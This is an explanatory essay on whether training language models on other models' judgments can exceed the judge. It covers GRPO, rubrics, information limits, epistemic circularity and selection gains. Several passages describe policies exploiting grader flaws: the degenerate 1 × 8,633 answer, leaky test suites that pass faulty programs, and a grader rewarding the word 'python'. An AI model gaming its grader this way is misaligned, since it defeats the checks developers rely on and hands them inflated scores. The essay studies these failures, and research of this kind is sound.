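# The circularity objection to training models on other models' judgments

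## How one model's judgment is used to train another

Developers commonly train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, using the judgments of other language models. One model scores another's answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model being scored so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. According to the circularity objection, such training cannot teach a model anything beyond the competence and values of the model that scores it. The objection matters in practice because developers now use this method for essays, medical advice, research reports and other work that has no answer key.

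The *policy* is the model being trained, viewed as a rule for producing answers. The *grader* is whatever assigns the reward, which may be a person, a program, an answer key or a model. A *judge* is a language model used as the grader. *True quality* is how good an answer actually is, which may differ from its score.

### One training step

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a typical arrangement in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They collected about 117,000 user instructions and had the policy, a small model such as Llama-3.1-8B, write eight answers to each instruction used in training. The eight answers differ because a model picks its words partly by chance. A judge then gave each answer a quality score between 0 and 9, and a training algorithm used the scores to adjust the policy. The researchers repeated this for up to 1,200 steps, which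 took around 120 hours.

The algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. GRPO compares the answers to one prompt with each other. From each answer's score it subtracts the group's average, and it divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The result is the answer's *advantage*:

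advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a policy writes four answers to the same prompt and a judge scores them 9, 3, 3 and 1. The mean score is 4. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) defines the standard deviation as the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Here the squared distances are 25, 1, 1 and 9, which average 9, so the standard deviation is 3.

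| Answer | Judge's score | Distance from average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | +5 | +1.67 |
| B | 3 | −1 | −0.33 |
| C | 3 | −1 | −0.33 |
| D | 1 | −3 | −1.00 |

The algorithm now changes the policy's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that answer A becomes more likely and the other three less likely, D most of all. In the basic version of GRPO, every token of an answer (a word or piece of a word) receives the same advantage, so a good sentence in a poor answer also becomes less likely. A limit on the size of each update keeps one lucky score from changing the policy too much. With the settings of Liu and colleagues, the algorithm gives no further credit for raising a token's probability above 1.3 times its former value or lowering it below 0.8 times. Many developers also add a *KL penalty* (for Kullback–Leibler divergence), a deduction from the training objective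 that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. *DeepSeekMath* gave this penalty a small weight of 0.04, while Liu and colleagues left it out because it brought no improvement in their runs.

The advantages depend only on differences between scores within the group. A stricter judge that scored the same four answers 8, 2, 2 and 0 would produce the same advantages, and a judge that gave all four a 7 would produce advantages of zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that a group with nearly equal scores contributes almost nothing to the update, however many of its answers were wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore had reason to want finer scores than whole numbers. They averaged the ten possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it, so a judge that assigned 60% to 6 and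 40% to 7 would yield 6.4.

This arithmetic does not include the true quality of the answers. If answer A earned its 9 with an invented statistic that the judge missed, the update still makes invented statistics more likely. The policy wrote all four answers, so the judge's only contribution to this step is their scores.

### Tasks with and without an answer key

A developer doesn't need a judge for a *verifiable task*, which is one whose answers a program or an answer key can mark right or wrong. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the model Kimi K2, gives mathematics and competition coding as typical examples, and writing a research report as a task usually regarded as non-verifiable. For a verifiable task, a program can compare a final number with the known solution or run code against a set of tests. The training step is otherwise the same, with scores of 1 and 0 in place of 9, 3, 3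 and 1.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reserves the word "verifier" for evaluators that are guaranteed to be sound and calls those without a guarantee "judges". A test suite can fail a program that every model involved rated as correct, whereas a judge's verdict on a research report depends on the judge's own knowledge.

People could mark the reports instead, and for several years they did much of this work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on human preferences between answers. Its main drawback is expense. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), an early comparison of human and AI feedback, estimated that one preference label cost $0.67 from human annotators and $0.06 from a language model, excluding the cost of training the annotators and setting up the model. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a lower cost for a run of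 50 training steps, each with eight answers to each of 32 prompts. The judge checked an average of seven criteria per answer and cost about $12 in all, or roughly a tenth of a cent for each of the 12,800 answers. One human label per answer, at the 2023 rate, would have cost about $8,600.

Some model judges need a lot of computing power. When Liu and colleagues used judges that reason at length before scoring, they set aside four machines with eight graphics processors each to train the policy, and another four to run the judge. But even a judge that needs this much hardware can mark thousands of new answers within a training step, at any hour, which no panel of annotators can do.

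*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) as a substitution. RLHF uses the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 for a given prompt, and RLAIF replaces it with the probability that a model prefers answer 1. The result depends on how closely the model's probability matches the person's, and on what training does with the difference.

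How closely a model's judgments match people's is less settled than theVpopularity of the method suggests. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) identify four assumptions behind the use of model judges, namely that they can stand in for people, are capable evaluators, scale and save money. The first two worry them most. Researchers usually defend a judge by showing that its scores correlate with human ratings, but the comparison is often loose. SummEval, a standard collection of human ratings of summaries, includes a definition of fluency and a five-point scale. Among the papers that tested judges against it, Chehbouni and her co-authors found that one gave the judge no definition of fluency, another used its own, and the scales ranged from 1–3 to 1–100. With such differences, a judge may agree with people without anyone knowing what they agree about. In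 *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) found that the usual check on a judge was still its correlation with some reference measure, and proposed a documentation standard to make the choices behind such checks visible.

### The graders in use and their human content

Graders differ in how much human judgment goes into them and when. A human rater judges each answer directly. To build a *reward model*, developers collect human preferences between pairs of answers and fit a model to predict those preferences by giving each answer a single score. They do this before the policy's training starts, and the reward model then extrapolates to answers that no annotator has read.

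A *prompted judge* is a general-purpose language model given an instruction such as "rate this answer from 1 to 10". It can judge an answer even if no person has rated any answer to the same question. People influence its judgments through the wording of the instruction and, less visibly, through its training on human writing and usually on human preferences.

A developer can limit the judge's discretion with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used lists of 7 to 20 items and gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and the avoidance of typical pitfalls 0.9. The reward is the weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the weight of all the criteria. In an invented example, a patient on blood thinners asks about ibuprofen. A good answer warns of bleeding (essential),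 asks which drug the patient takes (important), mentions paracetamol as an alternative (optional) and avoids telling the patient to stop the blood thinner (pitfall). An answer that meets only the first and last criteria earns 1.9 out of 2.9, or 0.66.

In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the judge receives the question, the answer and one criterion at a time, and returns "yes", "part" or "no". A model also writes the criteria, under instructions to make them fine enough to separate answers that are all broadly acceptable. GRPO needs that separation because tied scores provide no training signal. The sum of these verdicts is still an imperfect measure of quality, so *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as a proxy for the real objective.

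Whether a rubric contains human information depends on who wrote it and what it was based on. Gunjal and colleagues varied both when they trained the same small model with several kinds of reward. They tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians.

| Source of the training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's direct rating, no further help | 23.9% |
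| Judge's direct rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Adding a reference answer raised the score by almost eight points with direct rating and by about four with the model-written rubric. Rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer worked at least as well as those that people wrote, so the human contribution that mattered was apparently the content of a good answer. The third row is harder to explain, because those rubrics were written without a reference answer and still raised the score by eight points over the direct rating. This is perhaps partly because a stronger model than the judge wrote them, so the judge could use that model's knowledge. The same model, GPT-4o-mini, assigned the training rewards and graded the test, though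 for the test it had the physicians' criteria.

*Reasoning judges* write out an analysis before they give a score, which adds computation but no new human information. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the judges learned to score from about 164,000 examples labelled by a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and the reasoning judges also learned to imitate that model's written reasoning. Humans influenced the labels only through a page of rules on qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, and through what gpt-oss-120b had learned in its own training.

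In the most extreme case, a model judges its own answers, so the grader changes as the policy does. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the model of that name was trained without conventional reward models on tasks that are hard to verify. According to the paper, the policy itself scores the answers using rubrics, training improves its judging and answering together, and this required only a minimal set of human annotations. Kimi K2 also acts as its own critic on non-verifiable tasks, but its developers keep updating the critic with results from verifiable ones, so some information from answer keys and test suites affects how it grades essays.

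A model grader can also fill several roles in one experiment. In *MatrixReward* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote three to five rubrics for each of 2,560 queries. A second model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, scored the policy's answers during training and then marked the finished policy on all four final benchmarks. The policy was a smaller Qwen model. None of these steps requires a person to read the answers. If the judge overrates a certain style of writing, the policy will pick up that style in training, and the change will count as progress on the benchmarks.

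Chen and colleagues observe that every loop of this kind depends on the claim that some signal can replace human judgment. The claim is easy to understand when the signal is a test suite. But when the signal comes from a judge that has never been given an answer key and may have no more knowledge than the policy, most people who first hear of the method ask how the policy could learn something that the judge couldn't already tell it.

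## What the objection claims, in four versions

That question combines four doubts: where new information could come from, whether the judge's mistakes limit the policy, whose preferences the policy ends up with, and why anyone should believe the trained policy is better. A good answer to one may not answer the others.

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, conceded part of the objection while considering how a human overseer might reward a very capable system. Some actions have effects that take decades to appear, which is too long to wait during training, so the reward must include the overseer's forecast of those effects and judgment of how good they would be. Christiano concluded that this limits the trained system, in some sense, to the strength of the overseer. If the overseer is human, reinforcement learning yields only human-level reasoning about long-term consequences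 and what is good.

This concession is narrower than the general objection. The overseer can carry out an action and watch its short-term effects before scoring it, so the reward can reflect facts the overseer didn't know beforehand. Christiano also treated the limit as a problem to solve. He suggested training a system to reason well over short stretches, which a human can oversee, and then running that reasoning for longer. But if a language model takes the human's place, the limit falls to what that model can predict and what it happens to rate highly.

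| Version | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The policy's training data come from the policy itself. Processing data cannot add information about anything outside them. | Training cannot add to the policy's information about the task. |
| Competence | Training favours the answers that the grader scores highest. The grader sometimes scores a worse answer higher. | The grader's errors set a ceiling on the policy's quality. |
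| Values | On questions of what is good, a score expresses the grader's preference. Training makes preferred answers more likely. | The policy acquires the grader's preferences, whatever they are. |
| Justification | The evidence that the policy has improved consists of the grader's scores. A source cannot certify its own reliability. | Nobody has good reason to believe that the policy has improved, even if it has. |

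### No new information

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, derive the information version from the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem. The theorem concerns *mutual information*, written I(X; Y), which is the average number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Here X is the target, meaning whatever makes answers to the task right or wrong. Z₁ stands for the policy's parameters before a round of training, D for the answers that the policy writes, and Z₂ for the parameters after training on those answers. In a closed loop, each of these depends on the target only through the one before it:

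X → Z₁ → D → Z₂

One can split the information that D and Z₂ jointly carry about X in two ways, and the totals must agree:

I(X; D) + I(X; Z₂ | D) = I(X; Z₂) + I(X; D | Z₂)

The vertical bar means "given", so I(X; Z₂ | D) is what Z₂ adds for someone who already has D. It adds nothing, because the algorithm computed Z₂ from D and random numbers, and that term is zero. The last term cannot be negative, since mutual information never is. It follows that I(X; Z₂) ≤ I(X; D). The same reasoning one link earlier gives I(X; D) ≤ I(X; Z₁), and so:

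I(X; Z₂) ≤ I(X; Z₁)

In practice the algorithm also starts from the old parameters, but the conclusion holds because the new policy still depends only on Z₁ and chance.

Suppose a policy answers a large set of yes/no questions, with "yes" and "no" equally often correct, and gets 80% of them right. Its answers contain about 0.28 bits of information per question, out of a possible 1. A successor that copies those answers but flips one in ten at random will be right 74% of the time, and its answers will contain about 0.17 bits. No processing of the policy's answers alone can raise the figure above 0.28.

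The argument assumes that the training procedure has no other access to the target, so there can be no fresh human data, and the developer can't use a benchmark to pick the best of several runs. It also assumes that the random numbers are unrelated to the target and that no separate grader influences which answers the policy learns from. The inequality measures only the number of bits, not the work needed to use them.

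Some closed loops do decay as the argument suggests. Li and colleagues repeatedly trained a judge on its own previous verdicts and had it infer what each user wanted. The answers it judged stayed the same, but it accepted fewer of them in every round until it rejected nearly all. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed a model for 15 rounds in which it wrote its own questions and treated its most frequent answer to each as correct. Its accuracy on separate test problems peaked in round 4 and later fell. The fall fits the information version of the objection, but the earlier rise is harder to explain, since no separate grader had added anything.

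### What the information limit leaves open

Most training on model judgments does have a separate grader, and then the closed loop is the wrong description. Let S stand for everything that enters from outside the policy, including the grader's scores, the prompts and any rubrics. Li and colleagues show that the limit becomes:

I(X; Z₂) ≤ I(X; Z₁) + I(X; S | Z₁)

The new policy can have as much information about the target as the old one had, plus whatever S adds. This bound doesn't limit the new policy to what the grader knows.

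Suppose a test has 100 yes/no questions. The policy knows the answers to 60 and guesses on the rest. The grader knows 50, of which 30 are among the policy's 60. On the 20 questions that only the grader can answer, the policy sometimes guesses "yes" and sometimes "no". The grader scores the right answer higher, and training makes that answer more likely. Assume the grader gives both answers the same score on the 50 questions it can't answer, so training changes nothing there. The policy ends up knowing 80 answers, while the grader knows 50. This result depends on the tied scores, because a grader that confidently prefers wrong answers would erase some of the policy's knowledge.

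Some separate graders add very little. Li and colleagues count a judge as an external signal so long as it stays frozen while the policy changes. But a frozen copy of the starting policy contains no information that the starting policy lacks, so it can help later rounds recover what they have lost but can't take them further. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) make a related complaint in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. When one family of models supplies the proposals, the target and the judgment, a rising score may reflect growing agreement within the family without any gain in competence.

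A policy can become more skilful without new information. For example, the prime factors of 8,633 are 89 and 97. The number determines its factors, so in Claude Shannon's information theory, finding them adds zero bits for anyone who already has the number. Finding them still takes work, because someone who tries the primes in order, starting with 2, succeeds only at the 24th attempt.

Now suppose the grader can multiply but cannot factor. The policy proposes two numbers, the grader multiplies them, and the score is 1 if the product is 8,633 and 0 otherwise. A proposal of 83 × 104 gives 8,632 and scores 0. (The grader must also give 0 to 1 × 8,633, or the policy will learn to answer every question that way.) If one of eight proposals is right, its advantage is +2.65, and the advantage of each wrong one is −0.38.

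Over many such numbers, training favours whatever procedures lead to correct pairs. One of these is Fermat's method. The first square above 8,633 is 93², or 8,649, and the difference is 16, or 4², so the factors are 93 − 4 and 93 + 4. When the factors are this close together, the method takes one step instead of 24. The grader has no access to the method, but it can reward a policy that uses it just by multiplying the proposed factors.

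This case is easy because multiplication checks each guess perfectly with little computation, and some of the eight guesses are occasionally right. If the factors had 300 digits each, a guessing policy would score zero every time and learn nothing. Nobody has a check for essays as reliable as multiplication, and experiments have to settle whether judging an essay is easier than writing one.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) generalise the point. The data-processing inequality assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, for whom working out a consequence takes no effort. In one of their examples, a model that reads two primes and then their product can compute the product from the primes, whereas a model that reads the product first has to factor it. Shannon's theory assigns the same total information to both orders. Their larger example is AlphaZero,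 which reached superhuman strength at chess using only the rules and its own games. The rules and the learning algorithm have a short description, so by the classical measures the trained network contains almost no information that wasn't there at the start.

Their alternative measure sets a limit on computing time. Among all the programs P that run within the limit, they choose the one that gives the shortest total description of the data:

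length of P + average of log₂ (1 / P(data))

The second term is the number of bits needed to specify the data given the program. For the best program, the first term is the *epiplexity* of the data, the structure that a learner with that much computing time can extract. The second is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that still looks random to such a learner. Computation alone can increase either.

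Finzi and colleagues show this with rows of 64 cells, each on or off, where a cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps. Under rule 15 the models learned the pattern almost at once. Under rule 30 they made no progress, and under rule 54 they kept improving with more computing power. All three rules are equally simple to write down, but computation produced a trivial pattern under rule 15, apparent noise under rule 30 and learnable structure under rule 54.

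This also explains how accuracy could rise in the early rounds that Wang and colleagues observed. A model's most frequent answer over several attempts can draw on information that a single attempt often fails to use. Zenil and colleagues also accept that conservation of information sets a ceiling, and that a finite search determines how much of the available information a learner can reach. Still, Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has extracted, whether or not that structure is useful for a particular task. What AlphaZero learned was useful because the rules of chess determine who has won. When a model is the judge, whether the learning is useful depends on the judge's scores.

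### The grader's errors as a ceiling

Here g(y) is the score the grader gives to an answer y, and q(y) is the answer's true quality. Training pushes the policy towards the answer with the highest g. If training fully maximized g, the policy would always give that answer, and any shortfall from the best possible quality would come from the grader ranking a worse answer first.

Suppose a patient with influenza asks what to take. The policy recommends an antiviral drug in eight answers out of ten and an antibiotic in the other two, although antibiotics do nothing against viruses. If the judge wrongly prefers the antibiotic, training will gradually reverse these proportions and make the policy worse.

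Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026), in *Survival is the Only Reward*, state the competence version broadly. They argue that systems that learn from a measure set by people come to reflect their trainers' errors and omissions, and that adding a second model as a checker doesn't help because the two models tend to start cooperating tacitly. For the claim about cooperation, they cite only an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. Their own system avoids judges by keeping only behaviour that frees storage space on a computer, which has no obvious equivalent for essays or medical advice.

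The premises of the competence version are sound, but they support a weaker conclusion than people often draw from them. They imply that the policy is limited by the grader's ability to rank answers, not by its ability to write them. The multiplying grader, for example, ranks factorisations perfectly but can't produce one. The premises therefore don't rule out a policy that does the task better than the grader would.

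In another respect, the word "ceiling" is too generous. The highest-scoring possible answer may exploit a flaw in the grader, as 1 × 8,633 would, and can be far worse than anything the grader would write. How close a real policy comes to that answer depends on which answers it tries and how long training lasts. Making the grader cautious also has a drawback. If it rewards only what it can explain, it will give low scores to actions that have good results for reasons that are hard to discover.

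### The grader's preferences

In the influenza case the judge is wrong about a fact, but the values version concerns scores for which there may be no such fact. For example, someone thinking of leaving a secure job might get two equally accurate answers, one encouraging and the other mostly about the risks. A judge that consistently scores encouragement one point higher will produce an encouraging policy. Greater capability is the natural remedy under the competence version, but here a more capable judge with the same preference would make the problem worse, because it would recognise encouragement more reliably.

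The conclusion needs qualifying because training directly produces a tendency to write what the grader prefers, which may or may not amount to sharing the grader's preferences. The policy also already has tendencies from its earlier training on human writing. In GRPO, the grader only compares answers the policy has written, so at any one step it can strengthen or weaken existing tendencies but cannot add a new one.

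Values are also harder to separate from facts than this version assumes. Whether a plan is good may depend on whether it would leave people able to understand and control an AI system, which is largely a factual question. An overseer with good values who misunderstood the plans would reward the wrong one. Part of Christiano's concession about "what is good" is therefore about competence, and anything that helps a grader foresee consequences also helps it apply the values it has. Whether training could improve those values is a separate and harder question.

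### Evidence that the policy has improved

Suppose a judge's average score for a policy's answers rises from 5 to 8. Under the justification version of the objection, the higher score alone is no reason to think the policy has improved, although it may well have. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid compared circular reasoning of this kind to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him.

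In a better-known comparison from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, a man buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that what it says is true. Wittgenstein was discussing a person who checks a memory of a train's departure time by picturing the timetable. The picture can't confirm the memory unless the picture itself can be tested. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* records the underlying principle that justification consists in appealing to something independent.

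Running one judge five times on the same essay averages out the part of the score that is due to chance, but it doesn't remove the judge's biases. A judge that overrates long essays will overrate them in every run. Using several different models as judges is a better check, unless they got the same bias from a common source.

The philosopher William Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, examined the problem for sense perception. Suppose someone believes there is a goldfinch outside the window. Checking this by looking, studying a photograph or reading an instrument also relies on somebody's senses. If 97% of a large sample of such beliefs pass the check, using this record to argue that perception is reliable is *epistemically* circular, because nobody can claim to know the premises without taking perception to be reliable. The argument isn't *logically* circular, since the conclusion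 doesn't appear among the premises. The equivalent for a language model would be reviewing 1,000 of its own verdicts and confirming 970.

Alston held that such arguments can justify their conclusion if the source is in fact reliable and if a person can have justified beliefs without first knowing that their source is reliable, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Epistemic Circularity*. He also admitted that if crystal-ball gazing is reliable, its own record can show that it is. A developer choosing a judge therefore cannot use such an argument to distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones. *Selected Papers in Honor of William P. Alston* (2016) describes his overall position as "surprisingly divided".

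The encyclopedia also describes an example by the philosopher Jonathan Vogel. Roxanne's car has an accurate fuel gauge, but she doesn't know it's accurate. Whenever the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and notes that the two agree. After doing this many times, she infers that the gauge is reliable, although she has never looked in the tank. The MatrixReward experiment has a similar gap, because the model that assigned the training rewards also graded the final benchmarks.

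*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) applies this reasoning to agents, programs in which a language model calls on tools. In one example, an agent consults a "risk expert", which answers "High risk". The expert is another language model, but the program records its answer as an observation, as it would the result of a database query. Romanchuk and Bondar call this semantic laundering because a guess acquires the status of a fact merely by passing through a trusted interface.

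Their main theorem is that circular justification is inevitable if a program treats statements from the agent and from its tools as interchangeable, accepts every tool result as an observation, and lets statements written by a model affect which other statements it accepts. They infer that a model judge in such a system is structurally unsound, and that using a stronger model would not help. As a remedy, they propose labelling each tool as an observer (such as a sensor), a computation (such as sorting) or a generator (such as a language model), and never recording a generator's output as an observation.

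The theorem follows almost immediately from its assumptions, so it applies to a given system only to the extent that they describe it. Romanchuk and Bondar also define justification so that only new observations or independently validated rules can strengthen a claim, and they rate a generator's output as weak regardless of the generator's track record. That seems too strict. If people have checked a judge against an answer key and found it right on 950 of 1,000 questions, its verdict on the next question of the same kind is evidence, much like a reading from a tested thermometer. The claim about stronger models is also easy to misread. A stronger judge makes fewer mistakes, so a policy that learns from its scores may well improve more, even though the scores alone don't establish that it has.

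How far the justification version applies depends on what other checks exist. Alston calls a source *basic* if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability uses premises drawn from the source itself. Perception is plausibly basic, since people have no other way to learn about their physical surroundings. A language model that judges mathematics is not basic, because a program can check its verdicts. A model that judges research reports is not basic either, as long as experts can read some of the reports and check their claims. The justification version is strongest for questions on which no person, program or experiment can check even a sample of the verdicts. On those questions, it also counts against human graders.

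## Learning by selection: when judging is easier than producing

According to the competence version of the objection, a policy is limited by its grader's ability to rank answers, but a poor writer can still be good at ranking. Many people can tell which of two stories is better without being able to write either. If language models have the same asymmetry, a developer can improve a model by having it write many answers and training it on the ones a judge prefers. The judge may even be the same model.

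### Measuring the gap

The *generation-verification gap* is how much better the answers a model selects from its own attempts are than its average attempt:

gap = average quality of selected answers − average quality of all answers

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model could gain from judging its own answers, using two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem and scored each one, for example from 1 to 10, without seeing the answer key. The researchers discarded the low-scoring answers and used the key to compare the accuracy of the rest with that of the full set. The key played no part in the selection, so the difference in accuracy reflects the model's own judgment.

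Training can capture this gain if the answers to a question differ in quality, the scores contain some information about the difference, and the trained model reproduces the selected answers faithfully. If the trained model's answers are worse than the selected ones by some amount, the improvement is at least the gain minus that amount.

Medium-sized and large models had a positive gap in mathematics when they reasoned before scoring. The smallest models had almost no gap, although they solved some of the problems. When Song and colleagues let one model judge another's answers, the gap grew with the judge's capability and shrank with the writer's, because a stronger writer's mistakes are harder to detect.

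The most instructive test used Sudoku puzzles on a 4 × 4 grid. A few lines of code can check a completed grid, so judging is clearly easier than solving. A model with 72 billion parameters solved 9% of the puzzles, and selection raised this by 17 percentage points. A model from the same family with 7 billion parameters solved 2% and gained nothing from selection, because an easy check helps only a model that can carry it out reliably.

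### One round of selection and many

Suppose the policy is asked for a short proof, a question with many valid and many invalid answers, and is right 20% of the time. The judge accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 200 are right, and the judge accepts 160 of them. It also accepts 240 of the 800 wrong ones. A policy that learns to imitate the 400 accepted answers will be right 40% of the time.

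What happens next depends on whether the judge's errors change from round to round. If it reaches a fresh verdict each time, so that it may reject a proof it accepted before, every round favours right answers by the same ratio:

new odds of being right = old odds × (0.80 / 0.30)

The odds that a proof is correct start at 1 to 4 and rise by a factor of 8/3 in each round, without limit. But if each proof always gets the same verdict, the first round removes everything the judge would ever reject. The judge then accepts all the policy's proofs, including the 60% that are wrong.

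| Round | Right answers, fresh verdicts | Right answers, fixed verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 40% |
| 3 | 83% | 40% |
| 4 | 93% | 40% |
| 5 | 97% | 40% |

The competence ceiling applies when the verdicts are fixed. At the start, this judge assessed 72% of the policy's proofs correctly, but after one round it assesses only 40% correctly, because the only wrong proofs that selection kept are those the judge can't recognise. An algorithm such as GRPO might still shift the policy from one accepted proof to another by chance, but the verdicts no longer favour the correct ones.

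Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the theory of fresh verdicts for GRPO. If p is the policy's share of wrong answers to a prompt, it changes over time as follows:

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η sets the speed of learning, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and J is the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones. Only J can change the direction of learning. Wrong answers eventually disappear if J is positive and take over if it is negative. In the proof example, J is 0.5. With a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, a right proof starts with an average advantage of +0.82 and a wrong one with −0.20.

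Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors affect how fast a policy learns but not where it ends up. They trained a small model to write Python programs while flipping some of the rewards at random, and accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J, as predicted. But real training stops after a limited time, so slower learning can still mean a worse policy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, lists the final scores from these runs. The policy reached 20.8 with clean rewards, but with J at 0.3 it reached only 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances.

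*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports results for error rates close to those in the proof example. When the grader accepted 30% of wrong programs, the best average reward on unit tests was 0.893 if it missed 15% of right programs and 0.869 if it missed 30%. With both error rates at 5%, the best average reward was 0.892. Small differences between these figures mean little because most come from a single run, but errors of this size clearly did not prevent learning. Gupta and Joshi also report an experiment that the theory does not fully explain. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, even though J was 0.4, which should only have slowed its learning.

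In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 with a grader that consistently accepted wrong answers if they were close enough to the correct one. By about step 50, the grader was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave. Almost all answers then earned the same reward, and learning stalled below the level reached with an accurate grader. When the grader instead consistently rewarded any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell almost to zero. Random grading errors mostly just delayed learning.

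A judge can make the same error every time it sees a question and still do little harm, if its errors follow no pattern across questions. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions. The policy's score on a mathematics test still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% without the reversals. The reversed questions presumably had nothing in common that the policy could learn, so it learned the methods that worked on the other 60%. The example of a single proof request leaves out this kind of learning across questions.

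Practical graders fall between the two cases. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used real test suites that let some faulty programs through. If the suites' errors had been random, wrongly accepted programs should gradually have disappeared from the policy's output, but their share declined in only one of three model families and stayed flat in the other two, even in runs twice as long. When Song and colleagues repeated selection and training with models judging themselves, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of model size. Part of the first round's accuracy gain was spurious, because the smaller models had just learned to put their answers in the required format.

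A judge's error rates can also worsen as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. The first figure is close to the 70% in the proof example. If a judge with the second rejection rate still accepted 80% of right answers, it would accept 83% of wrong ones, and J would be slightly negative. The comparison used different models rather than one policy during training, so we don't know how often J becomes negative in a real run.

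### Sharpening

When the judge is a copy of the policy, the rise from 20% to 40% needs explaining, because the judge adds no outside knowledge. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, attribute any such gain to "hidden knowledge" that the model has but can reach only with a lot of computation. A user could get a better answer from the starting model by sampling 50 answers and choosing the best. Training on the chosen answers makes the policy more likely to give such an answer on the first attempt. Huang and colleagues call this *sharpening*, because it concentrates the policy's probability on answers that the model already rates highly.

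The simplest rating they consider is the probability that the model assigns to an answer as a whole. A model may need training to produce its own most probable answer because it writes one token at a time. Suppose it begins a solution with method A 60% of the time and with method B 40% of the time. Method A leads to three different answers, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, while method B leads to one particular answer with a probability of 0.9. A model that always takes the most likely option at each step will choose method A and reach an answer with an overall probability of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. It will never reach the answer through method B, which has an overall probability of 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36.

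Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable of all possible answers is intractable in the worst case. Huang and colleagues therefore approximated the search by sampling 50 answers to each question and keeping the most probable. Across seven models and six tasks, this was often more accurate than choosing the most probable token at each step. They then trained some of the models on the kept answers, and those models' ordinary answers improved too. The developer generates the 50 samples once, for training, and users get much of the benefit from a single answer.

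Huang and colleagues prove that once the most probable answer has a probability above one half, choosing the most likely token at each step always produces that answer, so training doesn't have to raise its probability further.

Sharpening, like factoring 8,633, adds no information, and it doesn't guarantee better answers. In one of the models tested, selecting by probability helped because right answers to mathematics problems tended to be more probable than wrong ones. In a subject where a model's most confident answers were usually wrong, the same procedure would make the model worse.

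### Ranking skill and diversity of quality

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, split the gap into two factors. They consider the simplest form of selection, in which a judge picks one of two answers to the same prompt:

gap = diversity of quality × ranking skill

The diversity of quality is the average size of the difference in quality between two answers. Ranking skill is the probability that the judge picks the better answer, minus the one half expected by chance, with more weight given to pairs that differ more in quality.

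In the proof example, let a right proof have quality 1 and a wrong one quality 0. Two attempts differ when exactly one is right, which happens 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), so the diversity is 0.32. If the judge accepts one proof and rejects the other, it picks the accepted one. Otherwise it picks at random. When exactly one proof is right, the judge picks it 75% of the time, which gives a ranking skill of 0.25. The gap is 0.32 × 0.25 = 0.08, so choosing between two attempts raises accuracy from 20% to 28%. This 8-point gain is smaller than the 20 points from discarding every rejected proof, because choosing between two is a weaker form of selection.

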